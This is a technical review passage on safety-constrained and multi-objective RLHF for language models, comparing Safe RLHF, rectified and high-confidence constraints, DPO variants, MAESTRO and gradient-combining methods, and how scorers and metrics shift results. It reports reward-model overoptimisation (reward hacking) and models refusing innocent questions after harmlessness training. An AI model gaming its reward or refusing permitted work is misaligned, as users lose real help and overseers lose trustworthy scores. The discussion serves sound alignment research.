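The first full case is Safe RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied to Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. They belong to PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group that also maintains Safety-Gymnasium, and their training algorithm is a version of PPO-Lagrangian. They went through three rounds of these steps:

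1. The current model writes three to six different answers to each prompt.
2. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The crowdworkers then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The team trains the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.
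4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model against both.

Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also looked for prompts that made the current model misbehave (red-teaming) and added them to the training prompts.

The helpfulness and safety rankings can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

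The loss for the cost model has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first part gives the more harmful answer a higher score. The second pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

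The penalty weight follows a multiplicative version of the usual update:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat{J}_C - d),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is a moving average of the cost. In the later rounds $\alpha$ was 0.04, so with $\lambda = 1$ and an average cost 5 above the threshold, one update raises $\lambda$ by 22%. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

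On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In pairwise comparisons judged by people, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. Under the standard Elo formula, these gains correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

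These are historical results for a weak model, and they don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also used new prompts, labels and scoring models. A more direct test replaced the adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the other's expense, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation. This favours the adjustable penalty, although a weight between the tested values might have narrowed the gap.

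### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

The group's labels and scoring models have stayed in use longer than the chatbot. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes an expanded dataset of 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with answers written by models from the Llama family. The dataset has 19 harm categories, three levels of severity and 166,800 preference comparisons. Some comparisons have separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others have a single overall preference.

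*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still used the group's reward and cost models, both trained on PKU-SafeRLHF data, to test a new constrained algorithm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to images with the same penalty update. Sharing data makes results easier to compare, but it can also let a blind spot in one set of labels affect a series of papers without showing up in any of their cost scores.

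### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they settled for a limit on the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation": very safe answers to some prompts make up for harmful answers to others. Four prompts and three invented models show how this works (the numbers are costs):

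| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I treat a small burn? | −12 | −20 | −1 |
| Tell me a bedtime story. | −10 | −18 | −1 |
| How can I read my neighbour's email? | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Write an insult about my colleague's accent. | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| **Average cost** | −3 | −7 | −1 |
| **Share of harmful answers** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Average of $\max(0, C)$** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

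With a threshold of −3, Models 1 and 2 satisfy the constraint and Model 3 fails it, although Model 3 is the only one that never gives a harmful answer. Model 2's average is much better than Model 1's only because its two harmless answers are scored as more harmless than Model 1's.

Unlike the simulators' costs, the costs in language-model training can be negative. This makes the general weakness of average cost worse, because no threshold on the average limits the share of harmful answers.

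Peng and colleagues also demonstrated this problem experimentally, starting with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on individual answers reduced the number of unsafe ones.

### A penalty for each unsafe answer

Their method, rectified policy optimisation, replaces the cost in the penalty with its positive part:

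$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\,C(x,y))\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A cost of −20 now counts the same as a cost of −1, so safe answers can't offset a harmful one. In each batch, the algorithm trains on safe answers for helpfulness alone and on unsafe answers for a mixture of helpfulness and low cost. The penalty weight grows by an amount proportional to the average of $\max(0,C)$ and never falls, though it has an upper limit.

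Peng and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method without reinforcement learning (explained below). They scored the answers in two ways. One was the cost model that they had also used for training, applied to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. The other was GPT-4, applied mostly to other prompts. The table gives the share of safe answers:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
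|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| | Rectified | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| | Rectified | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The rectified method leads on both starting models under both scorers. But it also has the lowest average cost, so part of its lead may come from stronger pressure towards safety rather than from preventing offsetting. Running Safe RLHF with a threshold strict enough to reach the same average cost would separate the two effects. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the Safe RLHF and SACPO models that their developers had already published, so differences in data and settings may also have contributed to the lead.

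The penalty on individual answers relies on the cost model scoring each one correctly. On balanced test data, the combined cost model of Dai and colleagues put 86% of answers on the correct side of zero. If it wrongly scores a good answer as harmful, a growing penalty teaches the language model to avoid that answer. A constraint on the average cost is less sensitive to such mistakes because low scores on other answers can offset a wrongly high one, just as they can offset the high score of an answer that is actually harmful.

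### High-confidence constraints

A different reply concerns estimation error. Even if average cost is the right measure, a finite sample of prompts may make it look lower than it is. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set aside some prompts for a final test. They train a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, $\hat{\mu} + K\hat{s} \le d$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost and $K$ is a safety margin. They then compute an upper confidence limit for the average cost on the $m$ reserved prompts:

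$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation there, $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the permitted risk of error. If $U$ exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns no model at all.

In 30 runs on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta = 0.1$, the new method never produced a model that broke the constraint. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects candidates that break the constraint. On Llama3.2-3B, with one run at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

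The new method's answers also scored higher on the reward model. When both models' answers were safe, the new method outscored Safe RLHF in 70% of comparisons on Llama3.2-3B and 92% on Qwen2.5-3B. This is surprising because a stricter constraint cannot raise the best attainable reward. The likely explanation is that the Safe RLHF baseline had not reached its optimum.

The guarantee does not prevent low costs on some answers from offsetting high costs on others. If Model 1's costs in the example were repeated across 4,000 reserved prompts, the upper limit would be about −2.8. The model would comfortably pass a threshold of zero, even though half of its answers are harmful.

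The meaning of the threshold is also less clear than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings, without the loss term that uses safety labels. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the ranking loss, so training does not set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful responses. They also acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, which a determined attacker can change.

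### Constraints on the tail of the cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the new model's answers and those of the starting model's answers from lowest to highest, and compare them position by position. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\right)dq \ \ge\ \kappa,$$

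where $Q(q)$ is the cost below which a fraction $q$ of answers fall, $w(q)$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

The weights determine whether offsetting is still possible. Changing from Model 1 to Model 2 counts as an improvement of 4 with equal weights, although the harmful answers are the same, but as no improvement when all the weight is on the worse half of the distribution.

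The experiments with Qwen2.5-3B fit this analysis. The team trained the models on data from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the Peking University group, with three seeds per method. According to the cost model, 55% of the starting model's answers were safe, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The version with equal weights reached 92%, no improvement over Safe RLHF. A version that weights only the upper tail, as CVaR does, reached 97%, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so ranking the two by average cost would reverse their order.

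Tail constraints can also fail. A version that concentrates on a single point of the distribution averaged only 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds.

### Methods without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and repeated sampling from the language model during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids most of this by training the language model on existing pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

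SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), applies preference training in stages, for example first for helpfulness and then for safety. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO instead edits the data, swapping the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. Ordinary preference training then needs no cost model. *BSO* notes that constrained DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), still needs auxiliary reward and cost models to prepare its training data.

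*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) removes the search for $\lambda$ during training. For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}$. The best penalty is therefore the one that minimises

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}\right]\right] + \lambda d,$$

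which researchers can estimate from the starting model's own answers. They then train once with that penalty, so $\lambda$ cannot oscillate.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, rather than during training.

These methods simplify the optimisation but not the definition of safety. SACPO and the one-shot method still constrain an average over answers, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. SafeDPO avoids this average but doesn't let the designer set a safety threshold.

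### Constraints against reward-model overoptimisation

All the methods so far use a constraint to limit harm. Constraints can also limit how far a model is optimized for an unreliable score. A language model trained against a reward model for long enough may learn to give answers that score well but that people dislike. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the data for a second reward model, which is used to train the language model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the training score usually keeps rising while the gold score improves only at first.

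Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended the idea to several rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The method has two stages:

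1. Train on the rewards without restraint and record the "proxy point", the values of the two rewards at which an independent evaluation score peaks.
2. Train a new model to stay as close as possible to the starting model, on condition that each reward reaches its proxy point. In the best version, $\max_\pi -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[R_i] = \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the proxy point of reward $i$.

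Over five seeds, this version had the best final evaluation score, slightly ahead of one that treated the proxy points as minimum values. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% gave worse results. The comparison was fairer than many because the ordinary PPO baseline got ten runs to tune its weights, the same number the constrained methods used to find the proxy points. The constrained method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

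The evaluation score was an average of automatic measures of wording and diversity, not a human judgement. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points. Like the Lagrangian method, it also has no guarantee for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses this gap.

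*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilds the constrained method with a learned reward model and a gold model. The proxy point varies between runs, so the paper uses the most conservative one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs no proxy point. Its reward is the probability that an answer beats a reference answer, which cannot exceed 1. An answer that scores 2 points above the reference on the reward model gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998, so raising the score further adds little.

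The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that strong optimisation against an imperfect score harms true quality once the model has moved far enough from its starting point. This applies to PPO and also to direct methods such as DPO, which do not use reinforcement learning.

Cost models also make errors, and a constraint on cost doesn't protect against them. In the Alpaca-7B experiment, the rectified method reduced the share of unsafe answers from 56% to 4% (a factor of 14) according to the cost model it trained on, but from 76% to 28% (a factor of 2.7) according to GPT-4. Overoptimisation could explain the difference, although the two models also scored answers to different prompts.

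### Which results survive a change of scorer

The papers score safety by average cost, the share of answers with a cost below zero, a judge model's verdicts, or human ratings. This table shows the cost model's results on six comparisons beside those of another scorer. Wins and losses are shares of pairwise comparisons, and the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Cost model: safe answers | Other scorer |
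|---|---|---|
| Rectified method and its starting model (Alpaca-7B) | 96% against 44% | GPT-4: 72% against 24% safe |
| Rectified method and Safe RLHF (Alpaca-7B) | 96% against 91% | GPT-4: 72% against 51% safe |
| Safe RLHF and SACPO (Alpaca-7B) | 91% against 81% | GPT-4: 51% against 60% safe |
| High-confidence method and Safe RLHF (Llama3.2-3B) | more for the high-confidence method | GPT-4: 46% wins, 29% losses |
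| CVaR version and Safe RLHF (Qwen2.5-3B) | 97% against 93% | GPT-4o-mini: 29% wins, 25% losses |
| Single-point version and Safe RLHF (Qwen2.5-3B) | 88% against 93% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% wins, 32% losses |

The improvement over an untrained starting point is the best supported result, since it appears under every scorer, including human raters in the case of Safe RLHF. The rectified method's lead over Safe RLHF is also fairly robust, because it holds for two starting models and is larger under GPT-4 than under the cost model.

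Differences among the other constrained methods are much less certain. The order of Safe RLHF and SACPO reverses on Alpaca-7B but not on Llama3.2-3B. This may be because Safe RLHF trains directly against a cost model and SACPO does not, so a cost-model test favours Safe RLHF. The high-confidence method's 46 wins and 29 losses come from only 100 prompts, and two equally harmless models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The CVaR version's small lead on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, is well within the variation between seeds. So is the single-point version's lead, which reverses the cost model's result.

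GPT-4 is not a fully independent check either. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025), the 28 people who labelled an 83,400-entry version of PKU-SafeRLHF had help from GPT-4. Dai and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to score an answer higher for harmlessness if it "follows the user's instructions", which brings helpfulness into a measure meant to exclude it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues used similar instructions.

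Human ratings are the best evidence here, but only Dai and colleagues report them, and their raters came from the same crowdworker team that labelled the training data. A test with new raters would show whether the model learned to avoid harm or only what that team considered harmful.

Harm scores, like the robots' violation metrics, should be reported with a measure of success, because refusals count as safe. The final Safe RLHF model refused to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, which a debating student might reasonably ask about. Scorers also disagree about helpfulness. Human raters found the final Safe RLHF model far more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but in tests by Peng and colleagues, the reward model scored a published Safe RLHF model 0.71 points lower than Alpaca-7B. The prompts differed and the model versions may have too, so the claim that Safe RLHF improves helpfulness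 is less secure than the claim that it reduces harm.

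## Language-model training on several rewards: how fronts are scored and what was found

Safe RLHF and its successors produce one balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developer sets through a threshold. Multi-objective training is meant to give each user a range of balances to choose from. Researchers compare these multi-objective methods by their fronts, as they do with simulated robots, but the scores come from learned reward models.

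### How researchers draw the front

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, follow the usual procedure:

1. They choose a grid of preference weights. For two objectives, the grid has 11 pairs, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.
2. For each pair, they train a model or steer an existing one, and it answers a set of test prompts.
3. A separate reward model for each objective scores every answer.
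4. The average scores for one pair of weights give one point on the plot.

One of their test prompts asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

There are three main ways to cover the grid. The most direct, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), trains one model per set of weights, using reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. It requires 11 training runs for the grid above.

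Merging is cheaper. Rewarded Soups trains one specialist per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_m w_m\,\theta^{(m)},$$

where $\theta^{(m)}$ are the parameters of the specialist for objective $m$. This relies on the assumption that a model halfway between two specialists also behaves halfway between them, although nobody trained it to do so. Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixed rewards, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other, and allows for the mixture when it computes the merging proportions.

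The third way is to train a single preference-conditioned model. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and trains on example answers labelled with their scores. Panacea feeds the preference weights into small matrices added to every layer. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, begins the prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains with PPO.

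### How MAESTRO chooses its training weights

Lee and colleagues found that no fixed way of drawing the training weights suited every pair of objectives. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the front for humour and helpfulness collapse. Drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\right].$$

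Here $\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}$ contains the model's average rewards when it receives the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that sum to one. Its parameters $\boldsymbol\alpha$ determine whether they are mostly balanced, mostly extreme or tilted towards one objective. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm draws weights for eight prompts, generates the answers and compares them with each other on each objective.
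2. It shifts $\boldsymbol\alpha$ towards the weights that did worst in this comparison.
3. It draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution and updates the model.

A weighted return can be low because of the shape of the front, even if the model needs no more training at those weights. If the attainable outcomes are (1,5), (3,3) and (5,1), the best possible return is 5 for a user who cares about only one objective but 3 for a user who weights both equally. Even a perfect model would therefore have its lowest return at equal weights. In the experiments, the distribution over weights concentrated on intermediate values. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the real conflicts are there, but the shape of the front may partly explain it.

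### Four metrics and their reference points

Lee and colleagues report hypervolume and three metrics based on the weighted return $s_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}$:

- The inner product is the average of $s_{\mathbf{w}}$ over the grid. It is the achieved version of expected utility under another name.
- The minimum scalarised return is the lowest $s_{\mathbf{w}}$ on the grid, so it describes the worst-served user.
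- The preference gap is the highest $s_{\mathbf{w}}$ minus the lowest, and a smaller gap counts as better.

Three invented models show how these behave on the 11-point grid:

| Model | Inner product | Worst return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each user the best of (1,5), (3,3) and (5,1) | 4.09 | 3 | 2 |
| Always produces (3,3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always produces (2,5) | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

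The second model has a perfect preference gap because it ignores the weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise reading the gap together with the worst return and the front. The worst return doesn't distinguish the first two models either.

The worst return and the gap also depend on where each reward's zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Suppose we add 3 to every score on the first objective. The third model now scores (5,5), with a worst return of 5 and no gap, and the second scores (6,3), with a worst return of 3 and a gap of 3. Their order has reversed on both metrics, although no answer has changed. The inner product still ranks them as before, because both models gain 1.5, but rescaling one of the rewards could change that ranking too.

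For hypervolume, the reference point is again a tenth of the range below the worst scores of any method. Because this point moves with the scores, the choice of zero for each reward doesn't affect the hypervolume, but the values can't be compared with those in other papers. For example, suppose a front consists of (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). If all other methods' scores also lie between 0 and 2, the reference point is (−0.2, −0.2) and the hypervolume is 1.84. If one weak baseline scores −2 on each objective at some weights, the reference point moves to (−2.4, −2.4) and the same front has a hypervolume of 16.36.

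A higher hypervolume in one paper than in another is therefore not evidence of a better method unless both papers use the same reference point, reward models and test prompts. If papers published the average scores for every set of weights, readers could at least recalculate hypervolume using their own reference point.

### What MAESTRO achieved

All the methods compared started from LLaMA-2-7B. The data came from HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant, released by Anthropic), BeaverTails and a collection of Reddit posts to summarise. The table shows the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five seeds and scored by the reward models used in training. The last column is the return of the best-served user, which is the worst return plus the gap.

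| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst return | Gap | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 2.3 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 2.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 2.2 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.9 |

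MAESTRO leads on all four published metrics. It also leads on all four when the rewards are humour and helpfulness, where its hypervolume is 8.87 and Bone Soups is second with 6.98. Its lead on the worst return is the least surprising, because its training objective is a version of that metric.

The last column shows a drawback of MAESTRO that the four metrics do not capture. The best-served user gets less from MAESTRO than from either merging method or Rewards-in-Context. Lee and colleagues say that the weighted return is much higher at the extremes than in the middle, so the best-served users are probably those who care about only one objective. For them, a specialist trained only on that objective is hard to beat. MAESTRO's gap is small partly because it serves these users less well.

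MORLHF took 101.94 GPU hours, more than 11 times as many as MAESTRO. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of runs, because one MORLHF run takes about 9.3 hours. The saving would therefore grow with a finer grid or more objectives. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO matches or exceeds MORLHF, but they support this only with plots, without hypervolume or other scores for MORLHF.

Some baselines may have performed below their potential. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea. They also left out a step of Bone Soups that extrapolates beyond the specialists, because the published code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Bone Soups was also sensitive to the mixture of rewards, and its front collapsed at the setting its developers recommend. However, MAESTRO outperformed Bone Soups at all three learning rates they tested, so its lead over this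 baseline doesn't depend on one favourable learning rate.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to follow the instruction or had only memorised one trade-off. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it for mixtures of humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse. With the same prompts, the trained models covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's. This is good evidence that the weights in the prompt affect the answers, even for a pair of objectives the model was not trained on.

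### Methods that combine gradients

A weighted sum can neglect one objective when the rewards conflict. Gradient-based methods instead look for an update that improves every objective at once. The standard one, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), calculates the gradient of each objective, which is the direction of change in the parameters that improves it fastest. It then finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length:

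$$\min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla J_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

If this length is zero, no small change improves every objective, and the policy is called Pareto stationary. Otherwise, a small step in the direction of the weighted average improves all of them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), point out that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate, which holds back those with more room for improvement. MGDA updates the model along the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 10, this average puts about 99% of the weight on the shorter one, so the update is almost parallel to it. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$. In the same example, the objective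 with the longer gradient then improves ten times as fast as the other with $p = 1$, and a hundred times as fast with $p = 2$. To save memory, GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer.

They trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and used the same two models to score the results. Harmlessness is the negative of the cost:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
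|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative, and would have been fairer with a stricter limit on Safe RLHF's average cost. The limit was 0, which the starting model already met with an average cost of −1.78, although 31% of its answers were harmful. Safe RLHF's training therefore put little pressure on the model to reduce harm further, and Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty weight fell quickly.

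To draw a front, Li and colleagues weighted the normalised gradients by the user's preferences and trained four models, with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the weight on helpfulness. This version mostly beat MORLHF at 40% and 60% but was slightly worse at 20% and 80%. Both methods' fronts completely dominated the Rewarded Soups front. They show the fronts only as plots and report no hypervolume.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, object that comparing full gradients takes too much computation for large models. Their method, PAMA, instead uses advantages, each a single number that measures how much better an action turned out than expected. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero. For a single action, this is the smallest of these values. If a word has an advantage of 2 for harmlessness and 0.5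 for length, PAMA uses 0.5, and if either advantage is negative, it uses zero.

He and Maghsudi estimate that, with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, PAMA reduces the work of combining the objectives from about $10^{12}$ operations to 10. Training still requires generating answers and computing updates, so the whole run speeds up by far less. They also prove that PAMA reaches a Pareto stationary point. As Li and colleagues note, every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary policy need not be Pareto optimal, so the proof does not guarantee a good trade-off.

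He and Maghsudi tested PAMA against a fixed weighted sum and MGDA-UB, a cheaper approximation of MGDA:

| Starting model | Reward | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| | length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| | length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA scores best on both objectives. On LLaMA-2-7B, it has the best harmlessness score and the worst length score, and none of the three methods dominates another. In a weighted sum of these raw scores, PAMA ranks first only if harmlessness has more than about 89% of the weight, and MGDA-UB ranks first otherwise. This result does not support the paper's claim that PAMA consistently outperforms the baselines. It also comes from a single seed, and each method contributes only one point, so the experiment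 does not compare fronts.

### Length, humour and rewards that barely conflict

Length is a convenient objective because a program can measure it without error. He and Maghsudi divide the number of characters by 140, so PAMA's score of 3.14 corresponds to answers of about 440 characters and MGDA-UB's 9.08 to about 1,270. But few users want the longest possible answer, so trading length off against harmlessness mainly tests the optimiser.

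Humour seems closer to what users want, but its reward also partly reflects length. Lee and colleagues use a humour classifier's score, which they say favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. They also prompt the model to be brief for humour and thorough for helpfulness. A front between humour and helpfulness may therefore largely show the difference between short and long answers.

The rewards also need to conflict for a front to be interesting. Lee and colleagues measured conflict by taking pairs of the starting model's answers and counting how often two reward models scored the same answer higher. Unrelated rewards would agree on 50% of pairs. Harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26%, and humour and helpfulness on 36% to 38%. On the summarisation task, summary quality and faithfulness to the original post agreed on 44%, so those two rewards were almost unrelated.

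If two rewards are unrelated, the same answer can often score well on both, so there is little to trade off. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even MORLHF's spread out only slightly. A narrow front is fine if one answer suits everyone, but such a pair of rewards can't be used to test whether a user can steer the model.

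The metrics also disagree more on such tasks. On summarisation, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume (0.79) but the highest inner product (0.67). Its weighted return ranged from −0.62 to 2.52, which suggests that it did very well on one reward and badly on the other. MAESTRO (1.478) and Bone Soups (1.470) effectively tied for the highest hypervolume, because the gap between them is much smaller than MAESTRO's standard deviation across seeds (0.111).

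### Scoring the same answers with other reward models

To test for overoptimisation, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's existing answers with held-out reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to its training procedure, which teaches the model to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. These results also appear only as plots, so it is unclear how much of MAESTRO's margin remained. They did not run this test for humour.

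The held-out models also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness reward. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out model gave them low ones. This happened with all the methods. A hypervolume based on the training reward would therefore have counted the refusals as an improvement.

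This raises doubts about the measured conflict itself. The harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked 26.0% of answer pairs the same way for HH-RLHF and 26.1% for BeaverTails, even though BeaverTails consists mostly of harmful prompts and HH-RLHF contains many ordinary ones. If the conflict came mainly from dangerous requests, it should be weaker on HH-RLHF. Part of it may instead come from a reward model that scores refusals highly whatever the question. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because refusal is the correct response there, but the hunting question they use as an example from it has an acceptable answer.

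### Is hypervolume useful for language models?

As in the simulated tasks, the main argument for hypervolume is that it scores the whole front, which a single average does not. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of harmless answers, a win rate for helpfulness, a truthfulness score and the mean of the three. In one comparison, MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives, has a higher mean than plain DPO (64.6 against 63.6). But a user who cares most about truthfulness would do better with plain DPO, which scores 67.0 on it against MODPO's 65.8.

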